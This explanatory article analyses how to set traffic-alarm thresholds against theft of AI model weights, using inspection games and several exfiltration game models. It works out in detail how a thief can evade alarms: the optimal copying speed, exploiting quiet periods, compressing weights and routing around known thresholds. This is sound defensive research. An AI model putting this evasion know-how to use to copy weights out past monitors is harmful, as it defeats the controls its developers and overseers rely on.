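# Setting alarm thresholds against the theft of AI model weights: what game theory can and cannot decide

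## Weights, outbound traffic and alarms: the background

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training adjusts. A language model produces its answers by multiplying and adding these numbers in a fixed pattern, so anyone who has a copy of the weights, knows the pattern and owns suitable computers can run the model. Exfiltration is the security term for copying data out of an organisation's systems without permission.

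One defence against the theft of model weights is to measure how much data leaves the data centre and raise an alarm when the amount is unusually high. The defender has to decide what counts as unusually high, and a thief who expects the alarm can adapt to it. Game theory is a natural tool for this problem because it is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

### What a stolen copy is worth, and how large it is

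A model's weights are the product of nearly everything expensive in its development: the computing, the data and the improvements in method. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who steals the weights avoids these costs and needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. RAND put the computing at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). The architecture is a much smaller piece of information than the weights, and a thief might even infer it from them. The stolen copy runs without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and nobody can recall it.

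Larger models are harder to steal because their weights take longer to transfer. For a model similar to GPT-4, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) assumes 1.8 trillion parameters of 16 bits each, a total of 2.88 × 10¹³ bits, or 3.6 terabytes. Transferring that much takes eight hours at one gigabit per second and 33 days at ten megabits per second. RAND expected the size of frontier models to make theft easier to monitor or prevent.

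How much a 3.6-terabyte transfer stands out depends on how much other data the service sends out. The same compression paper estimates that a user receives 240,000 bits a day if the service sends only text, and about 9.2 billion if it also sends images, voice and video. At those rates, the whole model is as large as a day's traffic to 120 million text-only users or about 3,100 mixed-media users. A service with a million mixed-media users sends out about 320 times the size of its model every day.

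### Thresholds and their two errors

Egress traffic is data that leaves a protected network for the outside. A simple monitor adds it up over a window, a fixed period such as an hour, and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. It can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm occurs when legitimate traffic alone crosses the threshold, and a missed detection when a theft is under way and the total stays below it. (Labs already restrict outbound traffic with hard caps too, but a cap stops the data, whereas an alarm only calls for someone to look.)

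Suppose that legitimate traffic per window follows a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that the threshold lies at μ + kσ. The probability of a false alarm in any one window is then

α = 1 − Φ(k),

where Φ(k) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below k. At k = 2 chance alone triggers the alarm in 2.3% of windows, and at k = 3 in 0.135%. With hourly windows, that is about 200 false alarms a year against 12.

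A thief who adds an amount v of stolen data to each window moves the whole curve to the right by v. The probability of missing the theft in a given window is

β = Φ(k − v/σ).

| Threshold | False alarms per window | Missed, thief adds 1σ | Missed, thief adds 2σ | Missed, thief adds 3σ | Missed, thief adds 4σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 2.3% | 84% | 50% | 16% | 2.3% |
| 3σ | 0.135% | 98% | 84% | 50% | 16% |

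Moving the threshold from 2σ to 3σ removes 94% of the false alarms. It also raises the share of windows in which a thief who adds 3σ goes unnoticed from one in six to half. On a given curve, reducing one error increases the other. The thief can also choose v. If σ is half a terabyte an hour, taking 3.6 terabytes in a single hour adds 7.2σ, while spreading the copy evenly over a day adds only 0.3σ to each hour.

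Real traffic has daily rhythms and sudden bursts, so a lab would have to take its false-alarm rate from its own records rather than from the normal curve. Even perfect records would not be enough to set the threshold, because the lab also needs to know how much harm each kind of error does and how often theft occurs. A lab can estimate how often equipment fails from past failures, but if thieves react to the threshold, the frequency of theft depends on where the lab sets it.

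### A small inspection game

Inspection games model this kind of dependence. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes them as games in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether an inspectee is keeping to obligations it has an incentive to break. Researchers have applied them to problems such as arms control, tax audits and fare evasion.

The smallest version of the game gives each side two choices. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) sets out such a game, and the table below adapts it to a lab and a thief, with one number changed. In the paper, the inspector gets a payoff of 1 for catching a violator. A lab doesn't profit from a foiled theft, so here its payoff from an inspection is −1 whether or not it finds anything. The first number in each cell is the thief's payoff and the second is the lab's.

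| | Lab inspects | Lab does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Thief tries | −1, −1 | 2, −2 |
| Thief refrains | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the lab always inspects, the thief won't try to steal the weights. But if the thief never tries, the lab would rather save the cost of inspecting. Once the lab stops inspecting, the thief tries, and the lab wants to inspect again. The stable solution is for both to choose at random, with probabilities that make the other side's two options equally good.

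Let q be the probability that the lab inspects, and p the probability that the thief tries. Trying gives the thief an average payoff of −q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − 3q, and refraining gives 0, so the thief is indifferent at q = 2/3. Inspecting gives the lab a payoff of −1 whether or not the thief tries, and not inspecting gives it −2p on average, so the lab is indifferent at p = 1/2. With these probabilities, the thief's average payoff is 0 and the lab's is −1.

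This pair is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. In their review *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity*, Iqbal, Gunn and colleagues (2019) write the condition as U_i(s) ≥ U_i(t; s_−i). Here U_i is player i's payoff, s is the whole set of strategies, t is any alternative open to player i, and s_−i is the other players' strategies. A player who chooses at random with set probabilities is using a mixed strategy. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and choices has at least one equilibrium if the players may use mixed strategies.

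In the solution, each side's probability depends on the other side's payoffs, because it is set to make the other side indifferent between its options. If the thief's penalty rises from 1 to 4, the lab's inspection rate falls from 2/3 to 1/3, while the thief still tries half the time. Kolokoltsov and colleagues credit the political scientist George Tsebelis with the observation that harsher penalties change the frequency of enforcement but not of crime.

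They also give a general formula for the inspection rate. If l is the violator's gain from success, f the penalty on capture and λ the probability that an inspection catches a violation in progress, then

q* = l / (λ(l + f)).

The table's values, l = 2, f = 1 and λ = 1, give 2/3 again. The formula holds only if constant inspection would deter an attempt, which requires λf > (1 − λ)l. If inspections catch 90% of attempts, the prize must be worth less than nine times the penalty. A criminal who faces prison may meet that condition. A foreign intelligence service whose operators are safe at home loses little if caught, and if its f is close to zero, it will attempt the theft however often the lab inspects. Inspection can still stop some of its attempts, but there is no longer an equilibrium in which both sides randomize.

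So far neither side knows the other's choice in advance. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one side, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other sees it and responds as well as it can. If the lab commits to inspecting slightly more than two thirds of the time, the thief does better by refraining. The lab's average loss is then about 2/3, all from inspections, compared with 1 in the Nash equilibrium. *Recursive Inspection Games* proves a similar result for a longer game in which the inspector has m inspections to spread over n periods. An inspector who commits uses the same inspection probabilities as without commitment, but the inspectee obeys while any inspections remain. After that, the inspectee violates in every remaining period, up to the number of violations planned.

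The inspector's commitment has to be believable, because an inspector who has deterred everyone would rather stop paying for inspections. Von Stengel imagines the inspector deciding whether to inspect by spinning a roulette wheel with verifiable odds. A lab that keeps its monitoring secret has no obvious equivalent way to make its commitment believable, although a thief already inside the network might learn the inspection rate by watching.

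**Zero-sum games.** In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is always the other's loss, so the payoffs in every cell add up to zero. The game in the table is not zero-sum, because when an inspection finds nothing, the lab loses 1 and the thief gains nothing. If we made it zero-sum by setting each of the lab's payoffs to the negative of the thief's, the lab would lose nothing by inspecting and could always do so. A zero-sum model therefore has trouble representing false alarms, which hurt the lab without necessarily helping the thief.

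Von Stengel's basic game is zero-sum and avoids the difficulty by capping the number of inspections instead of counting each one against the inspector's payoff. Suppose staff can inspect three of 24 hourly windows, and a thief needs only one window and faces no penalty beyond the end of the game. The best plan makes every set of three windows equally likely, and the thief gets through with probability 21/24. The inspector in this model does not need to know how many violations the thief plans or what each is worth. But von Stengel shows that this holds only if the penalty is a fixed multiple of the reward at stake, so the result does not cover a thief who risks the same prison term for the first gigabyte as for the last.

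### Who the thief is: RAND's five levels

The payoffs depend heavily on who is stealing. RAND defined five security levels for model weights by the strongest attackers that a system at each level can probably stop:

- **SL1:** amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks.
- **SL2:** most opportunistic attempts by professionals who make a moderate effort or pick no particular target.
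- **SL3:** cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee.
- **SL4:** most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, among them many intelligence agencies.
- **SL5:** most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions, of which even the strongest states run only a handful.

RAND introduces automated anomaly detection, which includes traffic alarms, at SL3 and hardware-enforced limits on the rate of output at SL4. For SL5, it called for keeping weights not used in production on a completely isolated network. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable.

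*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two people cited by the Financial Times in December 2026 put both labs at or just below SL3. If they are right, the attackers these labs cannot reliably stop are states, which also have the least to fear from an alarm.

### From the game to a threshold

The small game treats inspection as a yes-or-no choice, while a lab has to set a number. The survey by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, connects the two by treating inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing. Kolokoltsov and colleagues summarise the method, which has two stages. The inspector first fixes a false-alarm probability α and looks for the test that performs best against the violator's best way of cheating:

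β(α) = min over tests δ of max over methods ω of β(δ, ω).

Here β(δ, ω) is the probability that test δ misses a violation carried out by method ω. The outer game, in which the inspectee decides whether to violate at all, then determines the best α. For a monitor with one threshold on a normal curve, α determines k, which in turn gives the threshold.

A lab can, in principle, derive its threshold from a game if it knows its losses from theft and from false alarms, the thief's gains and penalties, and the chance of detecting each method of theft. The maximum over ω also covers only methods someone has written down. Iqbal and colleagues point out that Nash equilibrium assumes that players know all possible moves, while some of the largest security problems come from actions nobody anticipated. Whether game theory can set a frontier lab's alarms therefore depends on how much of this information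 the lab can obtain and how far the threshold shifts when its estimates are wrong.

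## A game of routes and speeds

The inspection games above leave out how much data the thief moves and along which path. *A Simple Data Exfiltration Game* (Caulfield, 2025) includes both in a model small enough to solve on a computer. The thief chooses a route out of the network and a speed, and the defender chooses an alarm threshold for every link. Caulfield had businesses in mind, in particular victims of ransomware gangs that copy files before encrypting them and then demand a second payment to keep them private. The mathematics does not depend on what the files contain, so the game can also describe the theft of model weights.

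### The network and the players' choices

The network is a directed graph, a set of points joined by one-way links. In Caulfield's example, an internal server holds the data and a host outside the network receives it. Route 1 passes through the company's desktops and route 2 through its internet-facing servers. The thief is already inside the network, and only the extra traffic can reveal the theft.

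Each round of the game corresponds to one window of a traffic monitor. On each link l, legitimate traffic follows a known distribution with mean μ_l and standard deviation σ_l. The defender picks a threshold T_l for each link, and an alarm sounds when traffic exceeds μ_l + T_l·σ_l. The thief picks a route and a number of rounds n. Stealing D units of data over n rounds gives an evasion speed of v = D/n units per round.

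Every link on the route carries the extra v. With normal curves, which Caulfield uses throughout, the probability that a round passes without an alarm is

P = product, over the links l on the route, of Φ(T_l − v/σ_l).

Each factor is the probability β of a missed detection from the formula for a single threshold. An alarm anywhere on the route leads to an inspection that finds the thief and ends the theft. To deliver the data of round i, the thief has to survive all the rounds up to i, which happens with probability Pⁱ. The thief keeps whatever got out before the alarm, so the expected reward is

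E[R] = v(P + P² + … + Pⁿ).

The defender pays for inspections and for lost data. False alarms occur whether or not there is a thief, and their expected cost is

C_base = C_insp × [sum over all links of N_l(1 − Φ(T_l))] / (1 − δ).

C_insp is the cost of one inspection. N_l is the number of connections that link l stands for: a link from one server to 50 desktops counts 50 times, because each connection can raise false alarms of its own. The discount factor δ, a number below 1, makes each round count a little less than the one before, and dividing by 1 − δ adds up the costs over an unlimited future. The total cost is

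C_total = C_base + C_data(P + P² + … + Pⁿ),

where C_data is the cost of data loss.

In the main example, D is 20 units, an inspection costs 100 and C_data is 100,000. The links have these distributions:

| Link | Route | Mean | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal server → desktops | 1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Desktops → remote host | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Internal server → internet-facing servers | 2 | 15 | 2.5 |
| Internet-facing servers → remote host | 2 | 10 | 0.25 |

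Only the standard deviations affect the outcome. The means cancel, since a threshold is a distance above the mean.

Suppose that both links on route 1 have a threshold of 2σ. The formulas then give the following results for a thief who spreads the 20 units over different numbers of rounds:

| Rounds | Data per round | Chance of surviving a round | Expected haul |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.07% | 0.0007 |
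| 50 | 0.40 | 44% | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 80% | 0.78 |
| 175 | 0.114 | 89% | 0.91 |
| 350 | 0.057 | 93% | 0.74 |

At one unit per round, the theft adds five standard deviations to the traffic on the link between the desktops and the remote host, and an alarm is almost certain. Slowing down helps the thief until the theft takes about 175 rounds. Going slower than that adds little safety, because legitimate traffic keeps triggering false alarms at the same rate, and in this model a false alarm also stops the theft.

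Caulfield first applied one threshold to all the links and varied it from 1.5σ to 3σ. On route 1, the most the thief can expect to steal is about 0.33 units at 1.5σ and about 9.5 at 3σ. But at 1.5σ each link raises a false alarm in 6.7% of rounds, about 50 times as often as at 3σ. Thresholds between these extremes gave the defender a better balance between theft and false alarms.

### The equilibrium

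Caulfield then let both sides respond to each other. To keep the computation manageable, he limited the defender to six thresholds per link, from 1.8σ to 2.8σ in steps of 0.2, and the thief to a list of durations from 1 to 350 rounds. With four links, the defender had 1,296 combinations of thresholds.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies, in which the thief takes route 2 about 67% of the time. The thief expects to get 1.10 of the 20 units, and the defender's expected cost is 919,293.

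In equilibrium, as in the small inspection game, the defender's thresholds make the two routes equally good for the thief, and the 67% depends on the defender's payoffs. It does not mean that route 2 is better for the thief. Route 2 would be better if every threshold were 2σ, since the best haul would then be about 1.28 units on route 2 and 0.91 on route 1.

The amount of data, D, mattered very little except to how long the theft took. As Caulfield increased D, the duration rose from 40–50 rounds to 280–350, while the reward, the defence and the division between the routes stayed about the same. The thief kept a roughly constant speed because alarms respond to speed.

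The variability of traffic mattered more. In one experiment, Caulfield gave the two routes identical links, kept σ at 0.5 on the inner links, which leave the internal server, and varied it from 0.25 to 2 on the outer links, which lead to the remote host. As the outer σ rose, the thief moved faster and got more. The defender put the lower thresholds on the steadier links. With the outer σ at 0.25, the outer thresholds were 1.8σ and 2.0σ and the inner ones were 2.2σ and 2.4σ. Once the outer σ reached 0.5, the inner thresholds were lower than the outer ones.

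This is because a given amount of stolen data is a larger number of standard deviations on a steady link. Caulfield adds that this placement reduces false alarms, but his formula does not support that, since the false-alarm rate 1 − Φ(T) is the same for any σ. A 1.8σ threshold produces as many false alarms on a steady link as on a variable one with equally many connections, but it catches more thieves on the steady link.

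When Caulfield varied σ only on the last link of route 2, the thief's reward again rose with σ. The thief's use of route 2 first increased and then fell. This may be because, once route 2 offers a large haul, even a small chance of theft there is enough to keep the defender guarding it.

### One link and unlimited time

With a single link, the thief's problem is simple enough to solve without a grid. Suppose the thief has unlimited time and more data to steal than will ever get out. Let x be the speed in standard deviations, T the threshold and p = Φ(T − x) the chance of surviving a window. The expected haul, also in standard deviations, is

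x(p + p² + p³ + …) = x·p/(1 − p).

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the average number of windows the thief survives. A higher speed increases the amount taken in each window and reduces the number of windows. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best speed,

x = p(1 − p)/φ(T − x),

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. Since p itself depends on x, the equation needs a numerical solution:

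| Threshold | False alarms per window | Best speed | Windows survived, on average | Expected haul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 2.3% | 0.48σ | 15 | 7.0σ |
| 2.5σ | 0.62% | 0.40σ | 55 | 22σ |
| 3σ | 0.135% | 0.34σ | 259 | 87σ |
| 4σ | 0.0032% | 0.25σ | 11,300 | 2,800σ |

Raising the threshold from 2σ to 3σ reduces false alarms 17-fold but increases the amount stolen 12-fold. The thief steals slightly more slowly but, with hourly windows, goes undetected for about 11 days instead of 15 hours.

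In every row, the thief's best speed is close to 1/T, and at that speed alarms sound nearly three times as often as they would without a thief. As a result, the haul is almost inversely proportional to the false-alarm rate, so a lab that halves its false alarms by raising the threshold lets the thief take almost twice as much.

The formula also shows why Caulfield's results did not depend on the size of the data. For a file that takes n windows to steal, the expected haul is the same expression multiplied by 1 − pⁿ, where pⁿ is the probability that the whole file gets out. If the file is five times as large as the expected haul, pⁿ is below 1%, so 1 − pⁿ is practically 1. Any further increase in file size adds data that the thief will almost never reach, so the best speed depends only on the threshold and σ.

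Model weights may not be large compared with the traffic around them. If σ is again half a terabyte an hour, the 3.6-terabyte model from the earlier example is only 7.2σ. A thief who chooses the best speed can expect to get 61% of it past a 2σ threshold and 96% past a 3σ threshold, in less than a day either way. If traffic were ten times steadier, with σ at 50 gigabytes an hour, the same file would be 72σ and the shares would fall to 10% and 68%. Making outbound traffic steadier can therefore protect the weights without adding false alarms.

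Compression helps the thief. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* reports shrinking a model of 1.5 billion parameters 16-fold with a loss of only 1.6% in accuracy on a standard knowledge test, after some retraining. If that worked equally well on the 3.6-terabyte model, the thief's expected share in the steadier network would rise from 10% to 72% at a threshold of 2σ.

A lab that sets its threshold first, knowing that the thief will respond with the best speed, can also use the formula to weigh the two costs. Let A be the cost of inspecting after every window forever, C_insp/(1 − δ), and c the harm done by each σ of stolen data. The lab then minimises

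A(1 − Φ(T)) + c × haul(T).

For one link with one connection, the best threshold is 2σ if A is about 270 times c, 2.5σ if it is about 3,100 times c, and 3σ if it is about 58,000 times c. If a lab can only guess at these costs and gets their ratio wrong by a factor of ten, the threshold moves by less than half a standard deviation, but that changes the false-alarm rate by a factor of three to four and the haul by a factor of about three.

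### How much depends on the assumptions

In the model, every alarm on the route ends the theft. At the best speeds in the table, about 35% of the alarms that stop the thief come in windows where legitimate traffic would have crossed the threshold anyway. An analyst who investigates one of these will see an ordinary burst of traffic that hides a small theft, and may well close the case.

Caulfield suggests adding a probability that an investigation finds the thief. He thinks the present model probably makes the thief hurry, because any alarm ends the theft. On a single link with unlimited time, however, imperfect investigations hardly change the best speed. If each investigation finds the thief with probability d, the expected haul grows by a factor of roughly 1/d. With d at 10% and a 2σ threshold, it rises from 7σ to 74σ, nearly as much as with a 3σ threshold and perfect investigations. A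 lab with a sensitive alarm and careless follow-up would therefore have to handle frequent false alarms while getting little of the protection.

The model also treats rounds as independent. Real traffic has quiet and busy periods, which help the thief even if the average risk per window is unchanged. Suppose half the thefts fall in a quiet period, where the thief has a 99% chance of surviving each window, and half in a busy one, where the chance is 88%. The average chance is 93.5%. A thief who faced that chance in every window would survive about 14 windows on average. But if the periods last long enough, the average across the two kinds of theft is about 53 windows. A thief who can observe the traffic could do even better by waiting for a quiet period.

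The monitor also judges each window independently of the others. A thief who adds 0.34σ to each of 259 windows raises each total only slightly, but a monitor that added up evidence over time could detect the pattern. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) make the same point in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* about data hidden in a model's answers, where patient attackers can stay within normal variation unless the defender combines evidence across responses.

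The printed formula for the defender's cost also has a problem. The reward formula multiplies the expected number of undetected rounds by v, the data taken in each, but the cost formula leaves out v. It adds 100,000 for every undetected round, however much data the thief took. Stealing one unit in a single undetected round costs the defender 100,000, while stealing the same unit over ten undetected rounds costs a million. A defender who minimises this cost is therefore trying to shorten the theft, which may not reduce the amount stolen.

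The error could be large if the computation shares it. For example, at a reward of 1.10 units and a duration of 150 rounds, the printed term would come to about 828,000, or nine tenths of the reported total of 919,293. If 100,000 were instead the loss per stolen unit, theft would account for about 110,000 of the total and inspections for almost all the rest. The published parameters omit δ and the numbers of devices, so readers cannot tell from them which reading produced the total. The general findings about speed and file size hold under either reading because they come from the thief's side of the game. The particular thresholds and the 67% may not hold, because they depend on the defender's costs.

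The total cost counts one theft, which is assumed to be certain, and an endless series of false alarms. If a lab thinks the probability of a theft is only 10%, it should multiply the data-loss term by 0.1, which raises the best threshold. The model also assumes that the thief loses nothing when an alarm sounds, so the threshold can limit the damage but not deter the attempt, as with the foreign intelligence service in the earlier inspection game. Finally, the thief's reward is assumed to be proportional to the amount stolen, although some thieves need the whole file.

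*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* assumes a fixed probability of detection per day, however fast the thief copies the weights out. If that probability is 1%, a theft lasting 33 days succeeds 72% of the time, and one that compression has shortened to two days succeeds 98% of the time. Under this assumption, the thief should always go as fast as the available accounts and hiding places allow, and a traffic threshold has no role. Caulfield's game is more useful for setting thresholds because it models how the risk of detection rises with speed. A thief would also face some daily risk that doesn't depend on speed, from an employee who notices something odd or a routine audit. Adding a constant daily risk to Caulfield's game would make the thief go slightly faster.

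### Earlier games and later ones

Earlier research had studied parts of this problem separately. Mc Carthy, Sinha and colleagues (2016), in *Data Exfiltration Detection and Prevention*, examined theft through the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into network addresses. Malware cuts a file into blocks and looks up names such as "block1.evil.com". The organisation's server forwards these requests to the attacker, who reassembles the file. Even cautious organisations let DNS requests through their firewalls, because so much depends on them.

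The defender in this model sets a threshold for each channel from a computer to an outside domain, receives unreliable alerts, and has to decide which domains to block. It incurs a penalty for monitoring and for each mistake, whether leaving a malicious domain open or cutting off a legitimate one. It can update its estimate, change the thresholds and keep watching rather than act on the first alert. The model is a partially observable Markov decision process, a framework for planning a sequence of actions when the true state is hidden.

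Mc Carthy and colleagues tested their method on a network of ten virtual machines, with real exfiltration software. They used a poor detector that, depending on the threshold, raised alerts on 35% or 45% of malicious channels and on 20% or 30% of legitimate ones. By combining alerts, the system classified 100 domains in about five steps on average, correctly identifying all the malicious traffic and 99.5% of the legitimate traffic. This is some evidence that a lab does not have to choose between trusting a single alarm and ignoring it. But the model is a planning problem rather than a game, because the attacker in these tests did not adapt to the defence. Mc Carthy and colleagues acknowledge this simplification in their conclusion.

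*A Stackelberg Game Model for Botnet Traffic Exfiltration* (Nguyen, Wellman and Singh, 2017) includes an attacker who responds to the defender's strategy. The defender has a limited number of detectors and places them at random points in the network, with probabilities the attacker knows. The attacker then takes over a limited number of computers and relays stolen traffic through them to an outside server. The theft fails if the path contains a detector; otherwise, the defender loses what the attacker gains. A companion paper, *A Stackelberg Game Model for Botnet Data Exfiltration* (Nguyen, Wellman and Singh, 2017), also covers attackers who use several paths at once.

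The possible placements and paths multiply too quickly to list them all. Nguyen and colleagues start with a few strategies for each side, solve that small game, add each side's best response to the solution, and repeat until neither side can improve. In one set of tests this took about 19 repetitions. On samples from ten real internet providers' networks, the resulting defence always did better than three simpler ways of placing detectors. In the most favourable case, the defender's average loss was 0.40, compared with 0.94 to 0.97 for the simpler methods. On the network with the highest loss, it was 0.86, compared with 1.02 to 1.11.

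These detectors detect every theft that passes them and never raise a false alarm, so the game doesn't address thresholds, but it offers a way to avoid the coarse grid in Caulfield's computation. He notes that his problem grows very quickly as devices and parameters are added, and a lab's network has far more than four links.

*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most closely related paper from 2026, though it concerns physical intruders. A defender places sensors along corridors and other links, and an attacker chooses routes to valuable targets. As in Caulfield's game, the attacker's chance of getting through unnoticed is the product of the chances at each link on the route. Instead of penalizing each false alarm, the model caps the probability that any sensor raises one.

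Lin and colleagues prove that this game, like the small inspection game, need not have an equilibrium in fixed choices. In their example, two separate routes lead to two targets, and the defender has one perfect sensor. The attacker prefers whichever route has no sensor, and the defender then wants to move the sensor there. The same cycle helps explain why both sides choose at random in Caulfield's equilibrium.

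Their paper also shows that the safest route is easy to find if the attacker can see where the sensors are. Taking logarithms turns the product of probabilities into a sum, so an ordinary shortest-path algorithm finds the route. The same method works for Caulfield's game at any given speed, with −ln Φ(T_l − v/σ_l) as the length of link l. A thief who knows the thresholds could therefore plan a route through even a large network by repeating the calculation for each speed. If the defender picks the configuration at random and keeps the result secret, the method no longer works in general. Lin and colleagues prove that the attacker's problem is then NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves all large cases quickly. This gives a lab a second reason to vary its thresholds and keep the current ones secret, though some cases of a hard problem can be easy, and a thief may accept a good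 route that isn't the safest.

Random defences are awkward to run, however. Kouam and Rass (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, restrict the defender to fixed choices, arguing that people who protect company networks need clear instructions. In their model, an intruder moves through a network towards a target while the defender is inactive, and the defender returns at random times. They compare an intruder who knows exactly where the detectors are with one who knows only probabilities and one who knows nothing, and treat the first as the worst case for the defender. A lab that prefers fixed thresholds could likewise plan for a thief who knows what they are.

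The attacker cannot choose a speed in either of these 2026 games, but can in an older one. In *Optimal Strategies for Detecting Data Exfiltration by Internal and External Attackers* (Durkota, Lisy and colleagues, 2017), the administrator sets thresholds and the attacker decides how much to upload. The results depend on how well the attacker knows the normal traffic.

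## Choosing thresholds under a false-alarm budget

In Caulfield's game, every false alarm lowers the defender's payoff. Durkota and colleagues instead give the defender a budget that allows false alarms in at most a fixed share of windows. Within that limit, the defender's only aim is to reduce theft. This suits a security team with a fixed number of analysts. It also makes the game easier to solve. Because false alarms no longer enter the payoffs, the defender's loss is a constant multiple of the thief's gain, and the game is in effect zero-sum.

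### Insiders, outsiders and two kinds of theft

The defender monitors how much each host (a computer on the network) uploads to one outside service. Hosts with similar traffic form a group, and the defender and the attacker both know each group's size and how much its members usually upload. The defender moves first and chooses either one threshold for each group or several thresholds with set probabilities. If there are several, the defender uses those probabilities to draw one at random for a host and keeps it for the whole theft.

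The thief controls one host and knows the probabilities but not the result of the draw. An insider, such as an employee at their own computer, also knows which group the host belongs to. An outsider who has broken in has to infer the group by watching the traffic.

Stolen data can add to normal traffic or replace it. Malware that runs without the user's knowledge usually adds to it, so the monitor measures the user's uploads and the stolen data together. An employee can stop all other uploads and send only stolen data, up to the threshold. An outsider could do the same by blocking the user's uploads, though the user might notice.

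Let a be the thief's speed, θ the threshold and γ the discount factor, which stands for the risk that the host goes offline or the data loses its value. A thief who replaces the normal traffic gets

a/(1 − γ) if a ≤ θ, and 0 otherwise.

At a constant speed, this thief either sets off the alarm in the first window or never does. For a thief who adds to the traffic, let P be the probability that the user's own upload o leaves enough room, that is, that o + a ≤ θ. The expected haul is then

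aP/(1 − γP).

With γ = 1, this is the earlier formula for a single link, x·p/(1 − p).

Outsiders do better if they adjust how fast they steal as they learn about the host. Suppose half the hosts upload more than 10 MB in 5% of windows, and the other half do so in 50% of windows. If an outsider sees one such upload, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or 91%, that the host is in the busier half. The outsider can then steal faster, because the threshold is probably higher. Waiting for more evidence has drawbacks, since data stolen later counts for less and the user's own traffic may set off the alarm in the meantime.

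Mc Carthy and colleagues treated the defender's problem as a partially observable Markov decision process. Durkota and colleagues treat the outsider's problem the same way, and their algorithm alternates between improving the thief's plan and the defender's probabilities. It stops when its upper and lower bounds on the haul are within 20% of each other, so the results for outsiders are ranges.

### Why it helps to choose at random

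If a host's normal uploads exceed 1 GB in 1.8% of windows, 2 GB in 1% and 4 GB in 0.2%, then 2 GB is the lowest of these fixed thresholds that stays within a 1% false-alarm budget. An insider who replaces the normal traffic will then take 2 GB in every window and never set off an alarm.

Now suppose the defender chooses 1, 2 or 4 GB with equal probability. The average false-alarm rate is still 1%, but the thief's prospects are worse:

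| Thief's speed | Chance that the threshold allows it | Expected haul per window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GB | 100% | 1 GB |
| 2 GB | 67% | 1.33 GB |
| 4 GB | 33% | 1.33 GB |

The thief's best expected haul has fallen by a third, and speeds of 2 GB and 4 GB are now equally good for the thief. The best random defence typically produces such ties. If one speed were better for the thief than all the others, the defender could use thresholds just below it more often and offset the extra false alarms by raising thresholds elsewhere.

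Starting slowly and speeding up to find the threshold doesn't help the thief if the stolen data replaces the normal traffic. In any window, the thief keeps the data only if the threshold is at least as high as every speed tried so far. The chance of that is no greater than the chance that the threshold allows that window's speed alone, so no sequence of speeds can beat the best constant one.

For insiders, Durkota and colleagues find the best probabilities with a linear program, a standard method for minimising a weighted sum when the constraints are weighted sums too. The unknowns are the probability σ(θ|λ) of using threshold θ in group λ and the thief's best haul in each group. The program minimises the average of these best hauls, weighted by the size of the groups, under three conditions:

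- No speed gives the thief more than the best haul for the group.
- The probabilities in each group add up to 1.
- The overall false-alarm rate stays within the budget B: the sum of P(λ)·σ(θ|λ)·FP(θ|λ) over all groups and thresholds is at most B.

P(λ) is the share of hosts in group λ, and FP(θ|λ) is how often their normal traffic exceeds the threshold θ. All the groups share one false-alarm budget, so the defender has to solve for their thresholds together. The computation took less than a second in the case study below.

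A linear program also shows how much a larger false-alarm budget would help. In the 1, 2 and 4 GB example, raising the budget from 1% to 1.1% and adjusting the probabilities reduces the thief's best haul from 1.33 to 1.17 GB per window. A lab could compare that reduction with the cost of investigating the extra false alarms.

Lisý, Kessl and Pevný found in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* that randomising also helps if each false alarm adds to the defender's losses. In their model, the attacker chooses how strong an attack to make, for example how many passwords to try per second, and is penalised if the defender detects it. On 34 sets of error rates measured from a real intrusion detection system, random thresholds reduced the defender's expected loss by 5–20%, and by 15% on average, compared with the best fixed threshold.

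In the password example, the defender used the threshold that worked best against ordinary attacks 54% of the time. It used lower thresholds often enough that a rational attacker made an attack less than half as strong as the best fixed threshold would have allowed. Lisý and colleagues also found that randomising between just two thresholds gives a substantial benefit, so a lab that wants to randomise could start with two. When they raised the attacker's penalty from 2 to 5 in a game with two thresholds, frequent use of the lower one could deter the attack altogether. Full deterrence is impossible in Durkota and colleagues' game, where the thief faces no penalty, as in Caulfield's.

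### The Google Drive case study

Durkota and colleagues tested their method on the uploads of 5,864 Google Drive users at a large company over 12 weeks. They added up each user's uploads in six-hour windows and sorted the users into seven groups with similar behaviour. They set the false-alarm budget at 1% and the discount factor at 0.9. With four windows a day, this budget allows about 235 false alarms a day across the company. The limit is an input to the model, not something it calculates.

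The table shows the thief's expected haul in megabytes:

| Defence | Insider, replacing | Insider, adding | Outsider, replacing | Outsider, adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best random thresholds | 23.7 | 3.6 | 18.7–24.8 | 3.1–3.4 |
| Best fixed thresholds | 33.6 | 5.0 | 24.2–29.9 | 3.8–4.5 |
| Same quantile for every group | 65.3 | 12.3 | 54.9–57.6 | 10.4–10.8 |
| Same threshold for every group | 68.9 | 14.5 | 65.5–68.9 | 14.0–14.6 |

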